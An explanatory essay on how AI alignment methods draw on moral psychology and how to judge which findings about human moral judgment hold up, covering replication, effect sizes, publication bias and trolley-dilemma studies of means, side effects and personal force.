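# Which findings about human moral judgment are robust enough to guide AI value alignment

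## Why AI alignment proposals draw on moral psychology

Value alignment is the task of making an AI system's aims and conduct fit human values. It involves a technical question of how to train a system towards a target and a normative question of what that target should be. In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) treat the two questions as interdependent because a developer's computing resources limit which targets are feasible.

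Moral psychology is the empirical study of how people judge right and wrong. Researchers give people stories, questionnaires and choices, and try to explain their answers. The researchers have no special authority over which answers are correct, but AI developers still use their results because they need some picture of human values to build a system that fits them.

### How current systems acquire values

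A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, gets its values from three places. One is the enormous body of human writing used in its first stage of training, which includes advice columns and forum arguments. By learning to predict the next word in this text, the model also learns a good deal about what people approve of, without anyone selecting these values one by one.

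In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare several answers to the same request. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer the raters will prefer, and then adjust the language model until its answers receive high predicted scores. The judgments of a few thousand people can therefore shape conversations that none of them saw.

Developers also write principles down. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written document and revises it. The developers train the model on the revisions, then use the same document to grade further answers and build a reward model from the grades. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment method, the model learns to reason through written policies before it answers. OpenAI's main document of this kind is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach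 to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

### Where claims about moral judgment enter

Many of the decisions in this process depend on how people make moral judgments, though a developer could make them without reading any psychology research. Each of those decisions rests on a design assumption, which is a claim about human moral judgment that must be true for a method of building or testing an AI system to work.

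How widely an alignment project needs to recruit raters depends on how much moral judgments vary between populations. For a data set called *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Each person saw up to 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and then rated six criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10, with the option of adding their own criteria. The researchers at OpenAI think moral judgments do vary, and warn that a different population would produce different criteria and different scores.

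They also had to combine the ratings. In the full version of the data set, a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion with sixteen raters counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single rater. A shorter version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per request. For a request about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and others wanted the relevant Islamic context. The short version omits both criteria but keeps a suggestion to use simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among their participants.

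Asking people which criteria matter to them also assumes that they can name what drives their preferences. CoVal offers a partial check. In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the requests, the answer that scored higher on the criteria was preferred in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The scores put about three in four pairs in the same order as the crowd's averaged ranking. The stated criteria therefore carry information about preferences, but they leave many individual choices unexplained. Part of that gap comes from raters disagreeing with one another, which no single score could capture.

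Written principles can contain psychological claims too. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally treats harm the model causes directly as worse than harm it makes possible through someone else's free action. It likens this to the standards people apply to each other, by which a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. Research can test whether people judge this way, and how consistently.

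Tests of language models' ethical competence also draw on moral psychology. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that ran such tests. Of these, 37 used artificial dilemmas, and 52 scored the models against a reference standard, such as the answers of paid online workers or the verdicts of experts. Nine organised their cases by moral foundations, more than used any other framework. These are a handful of basic moral concerns, such as care, loyalty and purity, proposed by the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and colleagues. Anyone who relies on such a test assumes that its categories capture real divisions in human morality and that the reference answers would be much the same if collected again.

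### The 2017 proposal to check the evidence

Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, asked for an organised effort to find out which of these psychological results hold up. They began from three principles set out by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: a machine's purpose should be to realise human values as far as possible, it should start out uncertain what those values are, and it should learn about them by observing human choices.

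One way to build such a machine is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the goals that would explain it. The same behaviour usually fits many different goals, so the program needs initial assumptions about which goals are likely. Sarma and colleagues wanted to take those assumptions from psychology and neuroscience. In an earlier paper, *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016), Sarma and Hay had looked to the emotional systems that humans share with other mammals. Better initial assumptions could let the program learn from fewer examples, which should mean fewer harmful mistakes if the machine is already acting in the world while it learns.

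The plan is only as reliable as the psychology it draws on, and when the three were writing, large replication projects had reported low success rates in several sciences. Because rechecking everything was impractical, they proposed looking for "linchpin results", findings whose confirmation would raise confidence in a whole body of research. Researchers would nominate candidates on an open wiki and debate them, either freely or by the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and revise after seeing what the others said. The three cited as a model the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that had organised mass replications in psychology and cancer biology with modest resources.

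Some disputes are too theoretical for a replication to settle. Sarma and colleagues suggested workshops, special journal issues and rapid expert discussion for these "linchpin" controversies. Their first candidate was the nature of emotion. One camp traces emotions to inherited programs that evolution has conserved, while the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and others hold that people largely construct them through social inference. Barrett also questions the methods behind much of the older evidence, so repeating one famous experiment would do little to settle the dispute.

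Little seems to have come of it. A year later, Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, called a community replication effort the "most immediate next step" and announced a project on the Open Science Framework, a public research platform, to collect suggestions for studies. The project appears to have produced no published replications. In *Value Cores for Inner and Outer Alignment* (2022), Safron and Hay turned, with other colleagues, to simulating how an agent's personality forms. The mammalian idea appears again in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways brain science might make AI safer. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications* proposes something close to the linchpin test, choosing papers for replication partly by how much other research depends on them, but those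 papers are about AI.

Sarma and colleagues imagined a machine that would know little about people until it observed them. Today's language models are trained on a vast amount of human moral commentary before anyone rates their answers, so the need for a hand-built starting point is weaker than it looked in 2017. But checking the psychology is, if anything, more important now, because developers rely on it in more places.

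### What recent proposals take from moral psychology

Levine and colleagues base their alignment proposal on a theory of how people reason. They start from contractualism, the view that the right decision is one the affected people would agree to under fair conditions. Real negotiation takes a lot of time and effort. Drawing on experiments, they argue that people approximate it with easier methods: following a rule, asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way (universalization), or imagining the deal that the people involved would strike (virtual bargaining). They propose that an AI system should choose among such methods as the situation requires.

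They state the choice formally. The ideal arrangement maximises the product of everyone's gains compared with having no agreement, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. Because the gains are multiplied, an arrangement that leaves one person with no gain scores zero however well the others do. The system picks the method *m* that gives the largest value of

E[ ∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ) − C(m, xₘ) ]

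where xₘ is the arrangement the method arrives at, Δuᵢ is person *i*'s gain from it, C is the cost of using the method, and E marks an expected value, since the system is unsure what people want. Simulating a negotiation is worth the trouble only when the better outcome outweighs the extra computing.

Levine and colleagues tested a simple version on existing language models, using 240 cases that an AI agent might face, such as whether to open a protected file when the collaborator who owns it can't be reached. In half the cases, everyone would benefit if the agent broke a common rule. Models prompted to follow rules did badly on that half. Models prompted to simulate a bargain were nearly perfect on all the cases but generated the most text, and models told to pick their method first fell between the two. The researchers had used contractualist reasoning to write the correct answers. High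 accuracy therefore shows that the models can carry out the method, but it is not evidence that the public would agree with the answers.

The efficiency argument would hold even if humans turned out to reason in some quite different way. Levine and colleagues also expect such a system to be good at interpreting human rules, because people themselves treat rules as rough summaries of agreements and so understand that a sign reading "emergency vehicles only" may admit a doctor in an ordinary car. This second advantage depends on people actually reading rules that way.

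*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), by Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities, borrows more modestly from moral psychology. It starts from the observation that many features of a situation influence moral decisions, but only some are morally relevant. UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of a co-author's university, gives the example of lying to a spouse, which people usually condemn but tend to forgive when the lie protects a surprise party. The day of the week should make no difference. Haas and colleagues recommend that testers vary both kinds of feature within one story and check whether a model's answers depend on the relevant ones. They advise against simply reusing tests made for humans, partly because the models' training text already contains those tests and the standard answers.

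In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) accept findings about human judgment as a basis for comparing models with people, but they object to treating a score on a moral foundations questionnaire as evidence of moral reasoning. A high score for care shows that the respondent notices harm. A utilitarian, who adds up the harm to everyone, and a Kantian, who will not use a person merely as a means, both notice harm but can still disagree about what to do.

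### The switch and footbridge cases

Two short stories illustrate that disagreement, and much of the research on moral judgment uses them or variants of them. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is on a bridge over the track beside a large stranger, and can stop the trolley only by pushing the stranger in front of it. Both actions would kill one person to save five, yet many people who would divert the trolley would not push the stranger. Both stories are sacrificial dilemmas, meaning that harming one person would prevent greater harm to others.

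A cost-benefit response, which psychologists often call "utilitarian", accepts the harm in order to save more people. A rule-based response rejects the harm, and is usually called "deontological", after theories on which some acts are wrong whatever good they do. The plainer names are safer because people's answers don't reveal their reasons. One person might approve of pushing a stranger in front of a trolley out of indifference to the stranger, and another might refuse because they doubt that a human body can stop it.

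AI researchers have adopted the stories as well as the labels. One test set in the survey by Snoswell and colleagues contains over 97,000 variants of the trolley problem.

### Three uses of a finding

If the difference between the two cases is real and competent researchers find it whenever they look for it, a designer could respond in three ways.

The designer could predict people's moral judgments. Kierans and colleagues define this task as estimating P(*j* | *q*, π), the probability that a member of population π gives judgment *j* on question *q*. A company building a rescue robot, for example, might predict that the public will object more to a robot that shoves a bystander than to one that diverts a vehicle. Such a prediction requires only a finding that holds in the population concerned.

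The finding could also guide how the designer collects and represents judgments. If people judge pushing and diverting differently, averaging their answers into a single score for willingness to sacrifice one person for many would be a mistake. A replicated finding is enough for this purpose too, provided that the aim is to record judgments accurately.

Experiments alone cannot determine which moral judgments deserve weight. Deciding whether a robot should treat pushing someone into the path of a threat as worse than diverting the threat requires an ethical premise, for instance that using someone's body as an obstacle wrongs them in a way that diverting a threat does not. Doing whatever the majority prefers also rests on an ethical premise, and a contestable one, since somebody has to decide which majority counts.

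Psychologists can show that a moral judgment responds to a particular factor, but this discredits the judgment only if we already believe the factor is morally irrelevant. If people turned out to condemn lies more harshly on Mondays, hardly anyone would want an AI system to copy them, because we believe that the day of the week has no moral importance. That belief didn't come from an experiment, and it is so obvious that we don't notice we are relying on it. In the footbridge case, people disagree about whether the push matters morally, so showing that judgments respond to it isn't enough to discredit them.

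Companies already make decisions of this third kind. Anthropic notes that many people accept white lies, such as pretending to love a gift, but it rules them out for Claude, partly because a system that talks to so many people has more trust to lose. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Where the two disagreed, it adopted some changes and, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki, deferred others or set them aside on grounds of principle or feasibility. The survey identified the disagreements, but OpenAI still had to decide whether to follow the public's views or the document.

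### Seven design questions

A designer who wants to build on moral psychology needs answers to these questions:

1. Which features of an action, such as physical contact or intention, change people's judgments enough that a test set or a written principle must keep them apart?
2. Do people reach different moral judgments when they reflect than when they answer quickly, so that it matters how long raters take?
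3. Do the moral foundations give a sound list of values to measure a system against?
4. What does a choice between two bad options reveal about the values of the person who makes it?
5. How far do moral judgments differ between countries, and how widely must a developer therefore recruit?
6. Do disgust, passing cues and mood shift moral judgments enough to distort the ratings that a system learns from?
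7. What has brain research established about human values that a designer could safely build into a system's starting assumptions?

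## How to judge whether a finding can support a design choice

Many experiments address each of these questions, but their quality varies. A designer can sort them with six checks. Has anyone repeated the study with enough people? How large was the effect when they did? Does it survive a correction for unpublished studies? Does the instrument measure what the researchers think it measures? Does the effect hold with other people and other materials? Does the design depend on an average, or on a prediction about one person? The checks are in this order mainly to save work, since there is little point in asking how well a claim predicts a single user if it fails to replicate.

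### Replication and power

A replication is a new test of an earlier claim with independent data. Its value depends on its statistical power, which is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Psychologists often express a difference between two groups as *d*, the gap between their averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). An experiment with 45 people in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.6. If the true effect is 0.15, the same experiment has about an 11% chance of detecting it, and would need about 700 people per group for an 80% chance. A failed replication with 45 people per group is therefore weak evidence against a small effect.

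The best recent estimate of how often published findings replicate comes from SCORE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports replications of claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The researchers preregistered the replications, fixing the hypotheses and analysis publicly before seeing the data. In 49.3% of the papers, the effect reappeared in the original direction and was statistically significant, which by convention means that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. About 40% showed no significant effect, and nearly 10% showed a significant effect in a different direction. The replication rate for the 58 psychology papers was 49.0%. Low statistical power explains few of these failures,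 because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

The headline replication rate depends on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling the old and new data and testing whether the combined effect is significant, which is generous because the original result counts towards its own confirmation. The lowest comes from checking whether the original estimate falls inside the replication's confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the new data reasonably well. An effect can also fail this test by turning out larger than first reported. For most design purposes, an effect's direction and current estimated size matter more than whether it matches the original number.

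Studies of moral judgment may replicate somewhat more often. Florian Cova and colleagues had 20 teams in eight countries repeat 40 studies in experimental philosophy, a field that uses surveys and experiments to study how people think about things like intention, blame and free will. About 70% of the studies replicated.

In *The Pipeline Project*, Schweinsberg, Madan and colleagues had 25 research groups test ten moral judgment effects that one laboratory had found but not yet published. In one study, participants read about an assistant who gives mice tumours for cancer research and another who shampoos gerbils for an expensive pet shop. They considered the first assistant's acts more praiseworthy but thought she was the worse person. This effect and five others met all the project's main criteria. One effect held up at a smaller size, one replicated in the United States but not consistently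 elsewhere, and two failed.

The original studies sampled 46 to 265 people, while the replications pooled at least 1,500 per effect (Tierney, Schweinsberg and colleagues, 2016, *Data from a pre-publication independent replication initiative examining ten moral judgement effects*). One of the effects that replicated came from the study with 46 people, which found that people blame a manager who mistreats only racial minorities more than one who mistreats everybody. A small sample is a reason to wait for a replication, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

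Both of the failed effects included a claim that people see no difference between two cases. One such claim was that people judge a company that ignores an accusation as harshly as one that investigators found guilty. Differences appeared when thousands of people took part. Small studies often find no difference because they have too few participants to detect one, so a design that treats two situations as morally equivalent needs support from a large study.

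Findings from other kinds of moral research may replicate less often than these did. The ten effects came from short written stories, which are easier to repeat exactly than experiments that try to alter people's mood. The original researchers also chose laboratories where they expected the effects to appear.

To check a particular paper, a designer can search the Replication Atlas run by FORRT, the Framework for Open and Reproducible Research Training. *Did you know this study was replicated?*, by Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler, describes the atlas's database, which holds over 2,100 pairs of original and replication studies. They warn that it is neither comprehensive nor representative, so someone may have tried to replicate a study even if a search finds nothing, and the share of failures in the database doesn't show how often replications fail in general. Large projects are easier to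 search this way. For example, the atlas entry for the Cova project, *Estimating the Reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, lists 39 target studies, including one by Joshua Greene and colleagues on whether mental load interferes with cost-benefit judgments.

### When a replication fails

A failed replication doesn't always refute the original claim. Chance can hide a real effect, the replicators can make mistakes, or the new study can differ from the old one in a way nobody recognised as important. Cova and colleagues, for example, could not reproduce a 2004 finding about how people in different cultures decide whom a name refers to, although other researchers have found the effect several times, including in children.

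Molly Lewis and Michael Frank had a similar experience with an experiment on how people learn categories. The original study reported a *d* of 1.49, and their first replication gave 0.17. They then ran four more replications in which they removed small differences from the original method, such as how varied the examples were (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022, *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*). The last gave 0.71.

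When a replication fails, defenders of the original claim can always say that the replicators missed some crucial detail. This defence deserves weight when somebody names the detail and shows that restoring it brings the effect back, as Lewis and Frank did. Even then, a designer has reason to hesitate, because an effect that disappears when experts repeat the experiment with slightly different examples may not carry over from a laboratory story to a conversation with a chatbot.

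### How large the effect is now

Even successful replications usually find smaller effects than the original studies. Tyner and colleagues compared effect sizes using the correlation *r*, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear association. The median fell from 0.25 in the original papers to 0.10 in the replications. The square of *r* gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other, so that share fell from about 6% to 1%.

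*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) found a similar decline. It repeated 28 published studies, several of them on moral judgment, with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Fifteen of the 28 effects replicated, and the median effect size (*d*) fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

A *d* is easier to interpret as a comparison between two people. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the chance that a random member of the higher-scoring group outscores a random member of the other group is

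Φ(*d* / √2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given point. The √2 is there because the gap between two random people varies more than either person's score does. A *d* of 0.60 gives 66%. A *d* of 0.15 gives 54%, when tossing a coin would give 50%.

This conversion works only when separate groups judge the two cases. When the same people judge both, researchers may divide the average difference by the standard deviation of each person's difference, as Schweinsberg and colleagues did. The share of people who lean in the average direction is then Φ(*d*). For a *d* of 0.5, that share is 69%, compared with 64% from the formula for separate groups, so the same *d* can describe different effects in two studies.

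### The studies nobody published

Publication bias is the tendency of studies with the hoped-for result to be published more often. In a subsample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 89.6% of the claims rested on significant results. This selection makes effects look larger as well as more common. In the experiment with 45 people per group, a difference must reach a *d* of about 0.4 to be significant. If the true effect is 0.15, every significant result in the right direction exaggerates it by a factor of more than 2.5. A meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies, will repeat the exaggeration if only such studies are available.

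Statisticians have several ways of correcting for this. One relies on the fact that small studies need larger effects to reach significance. The analyst fits a line through the results,

*dᵢ* = β₀ + β₁ · SEᵢ

where *dᵢ* is the effect in study *i* and SEᵢ is its standard error, a measure of its imprecision. The corrected estimate is β₀, the effect that the line predicts for a perfectly precise study. A variant uses the squared standard error. The pair goes by the name PET-PEESE. Its weakness is that small studies sometimes have larger effects for honest reasons, such as a more intensive procedure.

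Selection models instead estimate how much more likely favourable results are to be published. If they are five times as likely, each unfavourable study in print represents five that researchers ran, so the analyst gives it five times the weight. The true ratio is unknown, so some analysts try assumed values. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* (2026) uses a ratio of four as an illustration. The most severe correction discards every significant favourable result and averages the rest.

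A newer method, robust Bayesian meta-analysis, averages over selection models and PET-PEESE, giving more weight to models that predict the data better. Researchers compare these methods on simulated studies where they know the true effect. The simulations in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) differ in the bias they include and the measures used to score the methods, so agreement among several corrections is more reassuring than a favorable result from one.

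Research on "nudges", changes in how options are presented that are meant to steer people's choices, shows how much correcting for publication bias can change an estimate. A large meta-analysis had put their average effect at *d* = 0.43. In *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data with robust Bayesian meta-analysis and got 0.04, or 0.11 when they kept only the most precise result from each study. A different team got −0.01 with a selection model, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026). In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) report another average effect that did not hold up after correction.

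Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected that the nudge studies were so different that their average had no meaning, corrected or not. Maier and colleagues replied in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* and agreed that the differences are an important issue. Their original letter had already allowed that some nudges might work even if the average effect was zero. A designer can largely stay out of this dispute, because they need evidence about the particular change they have in mind rather than the average effect of nudges.

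It's still unclear how well corrections for publication bias work. In *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects*, Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared 15 meta-analyses with large replications on the same topics. The effects in the meta-analyses were about three times as large, and the usual corrections did not close the gap, so they concluded that the corrections were inadequate. Lewis and colleagues object that this conclusion assumes publication bias caused the gap. They applied the most severe correction to 13 of the meta-analyses, which cut the average effect from 0.39 to 0.17. In 62% of them, the corrected effect was still larger than the replication's.

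Some of the gap may therefore be real, because the published studies used different materials, often adapted to their participants. Lewis and colleagues also found a strong correlation (*r* = 0.72) between the two sets of estimates, so the meta-analyses were useful for judging which effects were larger, even though they overstated the sizes. When a meta-analysis and a large replication disagree, the replication is the safer guide to an effect's size, provided its materials resemble the situation the AI system will face.

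### What the instrument measures

A study with a faulty measure can give the same misleading result every time, so replication doesn't protect against a wrong interpretation. For one of the ten effects in the Pipeline Project, for example, participants rated 21 economic factors, such as machines replacing factory workers, for how fair they were and how good or bad they were for the economy. People tended to rate the unfair factors as bad for the economy, and this pattern held among more than 3,000 participants. Schweinsberg and colleagues suggest that moral disapproval may be distorting economic beliefs. But some participants may call a factor unfair *because* they think it damages the economy, which would produce much the same ratings. A designer could rely on the correlation between the two ratings, but would need further evidence about its cause to justify building a system that dismisses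 people's economic opinions as moral bias.

A questionnaire may have problems if answers to items meant to capture one value don't correlate, or if the scores don't predict behaviour that the value ought to influence. Other signs of a problem are that people give different answers a month later, or that the questionnaire lacks measurement invariance, meaning it doesn't measure the same thing in the same way in different groups.

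A noisy instrument also makes real associations look weaker. The observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no random error. If both reliabilities are 0.6, a true correlation of 0.30 will appear as 0.18. A psychologist can fairly argue that the underlying relationship is stronger than it looks, but a system that uses the same noisy answers has only the 0.18 correlation to work with.

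### Other people and other materials

Researchers often suggest that a replication failed because of cultural differences. Klein and colleagues tested this by giving the same materials to 125 samples. They found little difference between samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies and the others. The effects that did vary between samples were mostly among the largest. So an effect that is close to zero overall is probably not strong in particular countries, while a large effect is more likely to need checking country by country. However, the samples were less diverse than the list of countries suggests, because the average participant was about 23 years old.

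Schweinsberg and colleagues found one exception among their ten effects. Americans thought worse of a customer who leaves the whole tip in pennies than of one who leaves less money in banknotes, with a *d* of 0.74. Outside the United States the average was 0.30, with a confidence interval from −0.22 to 0.82, and in the Netherlands the effect reversed, at −0.46. The researchers suspect that tipping customs explain the difference, though they thought of this only after seeing the results. If they are right, people in all these places may judge character from small gestures but disagree about what this gesture reveals. An AI system that had learned only the American judgment would then misjudge a Dutch customer who tipped in pennies.

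Using identical materials at every site makes samples easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether an effect would hold with a different story. It can also change what the experiment tests. Lewis and colleagues cite a British experiment in which non-Muslim students imagined talking to a British Muslim, which made them more willing to do so in real life. When 35 sites in nine countries repeated it, 34 again used Muslims as the group to imagine, although attitudes to Muslims probably differ considerably among those countries.

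Moral psychologists often test a general claim with only a few stories. A study in which ten thousand people read the same pair of stories can measure precisely how their judgments of the two differ, but the difference may depend on some peculiarity of the plot, and recruiting more participants won't fix that. A designer who wants a rule about physical contact needs evidence from many stories, each told in versions that differ only in the contact.

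### Population averages and single users

Whether an effect is large enough depends on what the system will do with it. Suppose two groups of users rate how offensive an answer is, and 5% of the less sensitive group find it offensive enough to report. If the two sets of ratings follow bell curves that differ only in their averages, the share of the more sensitive group who find it offensive enough to report depends on the gap between those averages.

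| Difference between the groups (*d*) | Chance that a random member of the more sensitive group gives a higher rating than a random member of the other | Share of the more sensitive group who would report the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 13% |
| 1.4 | 84% | 40% |

Even a *d* of 0.1 can matter for a population. Among a million users in the more sensitive group, it would mean about 61,000 reports instead of 50,000, which could be a good reason to change a default answer. But it is almost useless for predicting one user's judgment. If we pick one user from each group and guess that the one from the more sensitive group will give the higher rating, we will be right only 53% of the time. An *r* of 0.10 is also almost useless for individual prediction, because one measure explains only 1% of the variation in the other and knowing it narrows the margin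 of error by about half of one percent.

Differences of *d* = 0.3 or 0.5 are large enough to affect whom a developer should recruit as raters, but many guesses about individuals based on them would still be wrong. A *d* of 1.4 could support a first guess about a single user. That guess would be wrong for about one pair in six, so the system should drop it as soon as the user gives better evidence.

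An average effect can also hide differences between people. A *d* of 0.3 could mean that everyone shifts a little, or that three people in ten shift by one standard deviation and the rest don't shift. A single modest change to the default might suit nearly everyone in the first case, but in the second it would be too much for most users and too little for the others. Comparing the averages of two separate groups can't distinguish these cases, so researchers would have to measure the same people repeatedly.

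Some mistakes are also more serious than others. If a test author distinguishes two kinds of harm and the distinction turns out to be spurious, the test only has some unnecessary items. A developer who infers users' moral views from their nationality will misjudge many of them even if the national difference is real.

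## Which features of an action change moral judgments

A rescue system that scored its options only by who lives and who dies would treat diverting a trolley onto one person and pushing one person in front of it as the same choice. Developers who reject that approach assume that, to predict or respect human judgment, a system must represent how a harm comes about as well as how bad it is. Anthropic relies on this assumption in its constitution for Claude, which treats harm the model causes directly as worse than harm it makes possible through someone else's free choice.

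Psychologists test whether a feature of an action changes moral judgments by using pairs of stories that should have the same outcome and differ only in that feature. They have studied four features far more than others: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether the agent uses bodily force, whether the agent acts or stands by, and whether a side effect is good or bad. Many of the best-known pairs differ in several ways, which makes their results easy to misread.

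### Harm as a means or a side effect

A harm is a means when the plan depends on it, which can be checked by asking whether the plan would still work without the victim. In the switch case, the five people would still live if nobody were on the side track, so the one death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, the trolley would not stop if there were nobody to push, so the harm is a means.

The doctrine of double effect, an old principle of Catholic moral theology, in its simple form allows some harms that a person foresees as side effects of a good aim, but forbids the same harms as means. It would permit an air force to bomb a weapons factory knowing that civilians nearby will die, but not to bomb civilians to end the war sooner. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) note in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* that the doctrine underlies policies on abortion,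 euthanasia and armed conflict.

In a study published in 2007, Marc Hauser and colleagues tested whether ordinary people judge this way. They compared the footbridge case with a version of the switch case in which someone aboard a runaway train turns it onto a side track. Of 2,646 people, 89% thought turning the train was permissible and 11% thought pushing the man was, an effect size of *d* = 2.50. When Klein and colleagues repeated the comparison with 6,842 people, the figures were 71% and 17%, and *d* fell to 1.35. This effect was about half the original but still very large, and it was statistically significant in every sample. The difference was somewhat smaller among people who already knew the trolley problem (*d* = 1.20) than among those who didn't (*d* = 1.47).

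Pushing a man off a bridge also involves force and close contact, so this pair does not show that the means/side-effect distinction is responsible. Hauser and colleagues wrote another pair without those differences. In both stories, a man can throw a switch that sends the trolley onto a side track, which rejoins the main track before the five people. In Ned's story, the trolley will stop only if it hits a heavy man standing on the side track. In Oscar's story, a man is also standing on the side track, but a heavy object behind him would stop the trolley even if he weren't there.

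In the original study, 72% of participants found Oscar's action permissible and 56% found Ned's permissible. In Klein and colleagues' replication with 7,923 people, the figures were 64% and 53%, and the effect size (*d*) was 0.25, not far below the original 0.34. Whether participants already knew the trolley problem made hardly any difference. But the effect was statistically significant in only 18% of the individual samples, as expected for an effect this small.

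People do distinguish means from side effects, but the gap is 11 percentage points when the stories differ in little else. The gap is 54 points in the more famous pair of stories, which also differ in other ways. A designer who used the larger gap to measure how much people care about using someone as a means would badly overestimate it.

A meta-analysis by May and Feltz (2017), *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, also found a difference between judgments of harm used as a means and harm caused as a side effect. Across 101 published and unpublished results from 24,058 participants, the difference averaged 0.87 standard deviations, which May and Feltz call small, although it is large by the usual conventions. Its size depended mainly on whether the harm involved personal contact. The difference was larger in stories with contact and smaller in stories without it, so the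 average is a poor guide to either.

### Personal force

An agent uses personal force when their own muscles directly produce the force that harms someone. Joshua Greene and colleagues isolated this factor in a 2009 study by comparing two versions of the footbridge case. The bystander pushes the stranger off the bridge with a pole in one version and flips a switch that opens a trapdoor in the other. In both, the stranger's body stops the trolley, and the bystander never touches the stranger. People found pushing with the pole less acceptable than flipping the switch.

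Greene and colleagues also found no difference between pushing someone with the pole and pushing by hand, which suggests that people respond to the force rather than the touch. Using someone as a means lowered people's ratings more when the agent also used personal force.

Bago and colleagues repeated this work on a much larger scale. Teams at 140 laboratories recruited participants in 45 countries, and 27,502 people finished the survey. Each person read one version of the trolley story and a parallel story about a speedboat and people drowning at sea, then rated the action in each from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable). The researchers sorted the countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters from an earlier survey of moral preferences.

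Bago and colleagues measured evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. A value of 10 means the data are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none. They decided beforehand to count anything above 10 as strong evidence for an effect, anything below 1/10 as strong evidence against it, and values in between as inconclusive.

The effect of personal force passed this threshold in every cluster and with both stories. The effect size (*d*) in the table is the difference between ratings of the trapdoor and pole versions.

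| Cluster | Trolley, main analysis | Trolley, people familiar with such dilemmas kept | Speedboat, main analysis | Speedboat, people familiar with such dilemmas kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Southern | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Western | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

These effects are close to the *d* of 0.4 from the original study that the researchers used to plan their sample, so this finding has shrunk much less than most. But the effects are too small to predict one person's rating reliably. Like Greene and colleagues, Bago and colleagues found no evidence that touching the victim matters.

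### The discarded participants

The main analysis left out 80.6% of the people who finished the survey. The most common reason was familiarity with dilemmas of this kind, which 52.7% of all participants reported. The researchers feared these people would give answers they had picked up from a course or an article. They also removed people who got a question about the story wrong, found the material confusing, had technical problems, took the survey in a language other than their native one, or agreed with absurd statements, such as that they were born on 30 February. Many people were excluded for more than one reason.

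Each exclusion rule is reasonable, but together they could distort the sample. College-educated people are more likely to have encountered the trolley problem, and weaker readers are more likely to fail a question about a story. The rules also affected the clusters unequally. The material confused 19.4% of participants in the Eastern cluster and 9.4% in the Western cluster, perhaps because American researchers had written the speedboat stories for American readers.

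Bago and colleagues therefore reran the analysis with the familiar participants included, which raised the number of usable answers to the trolley stories from 5,553 to 13,368. The personal force effect barely changed in most comparisons, as the table shows. It also remained clear in every cluster when they excluded nobody.

Including every participant did weaken another effect, the difference between the ordinary switch case and the trapdoor version, in which the victim's body is needed but the agent still only flips a switch. In the Western cluster, the difference was 0.70 in the main analysis, 0.64 when participants familiar with such dilemmas were included, and 0.34 when nobody was removed. So the drop came mostly from people who had misread the story, been confused or answered carelessly. When developers pay raters to work through hundreds of items, those who skim will seem to care less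 about how a harm comes about than they really do.

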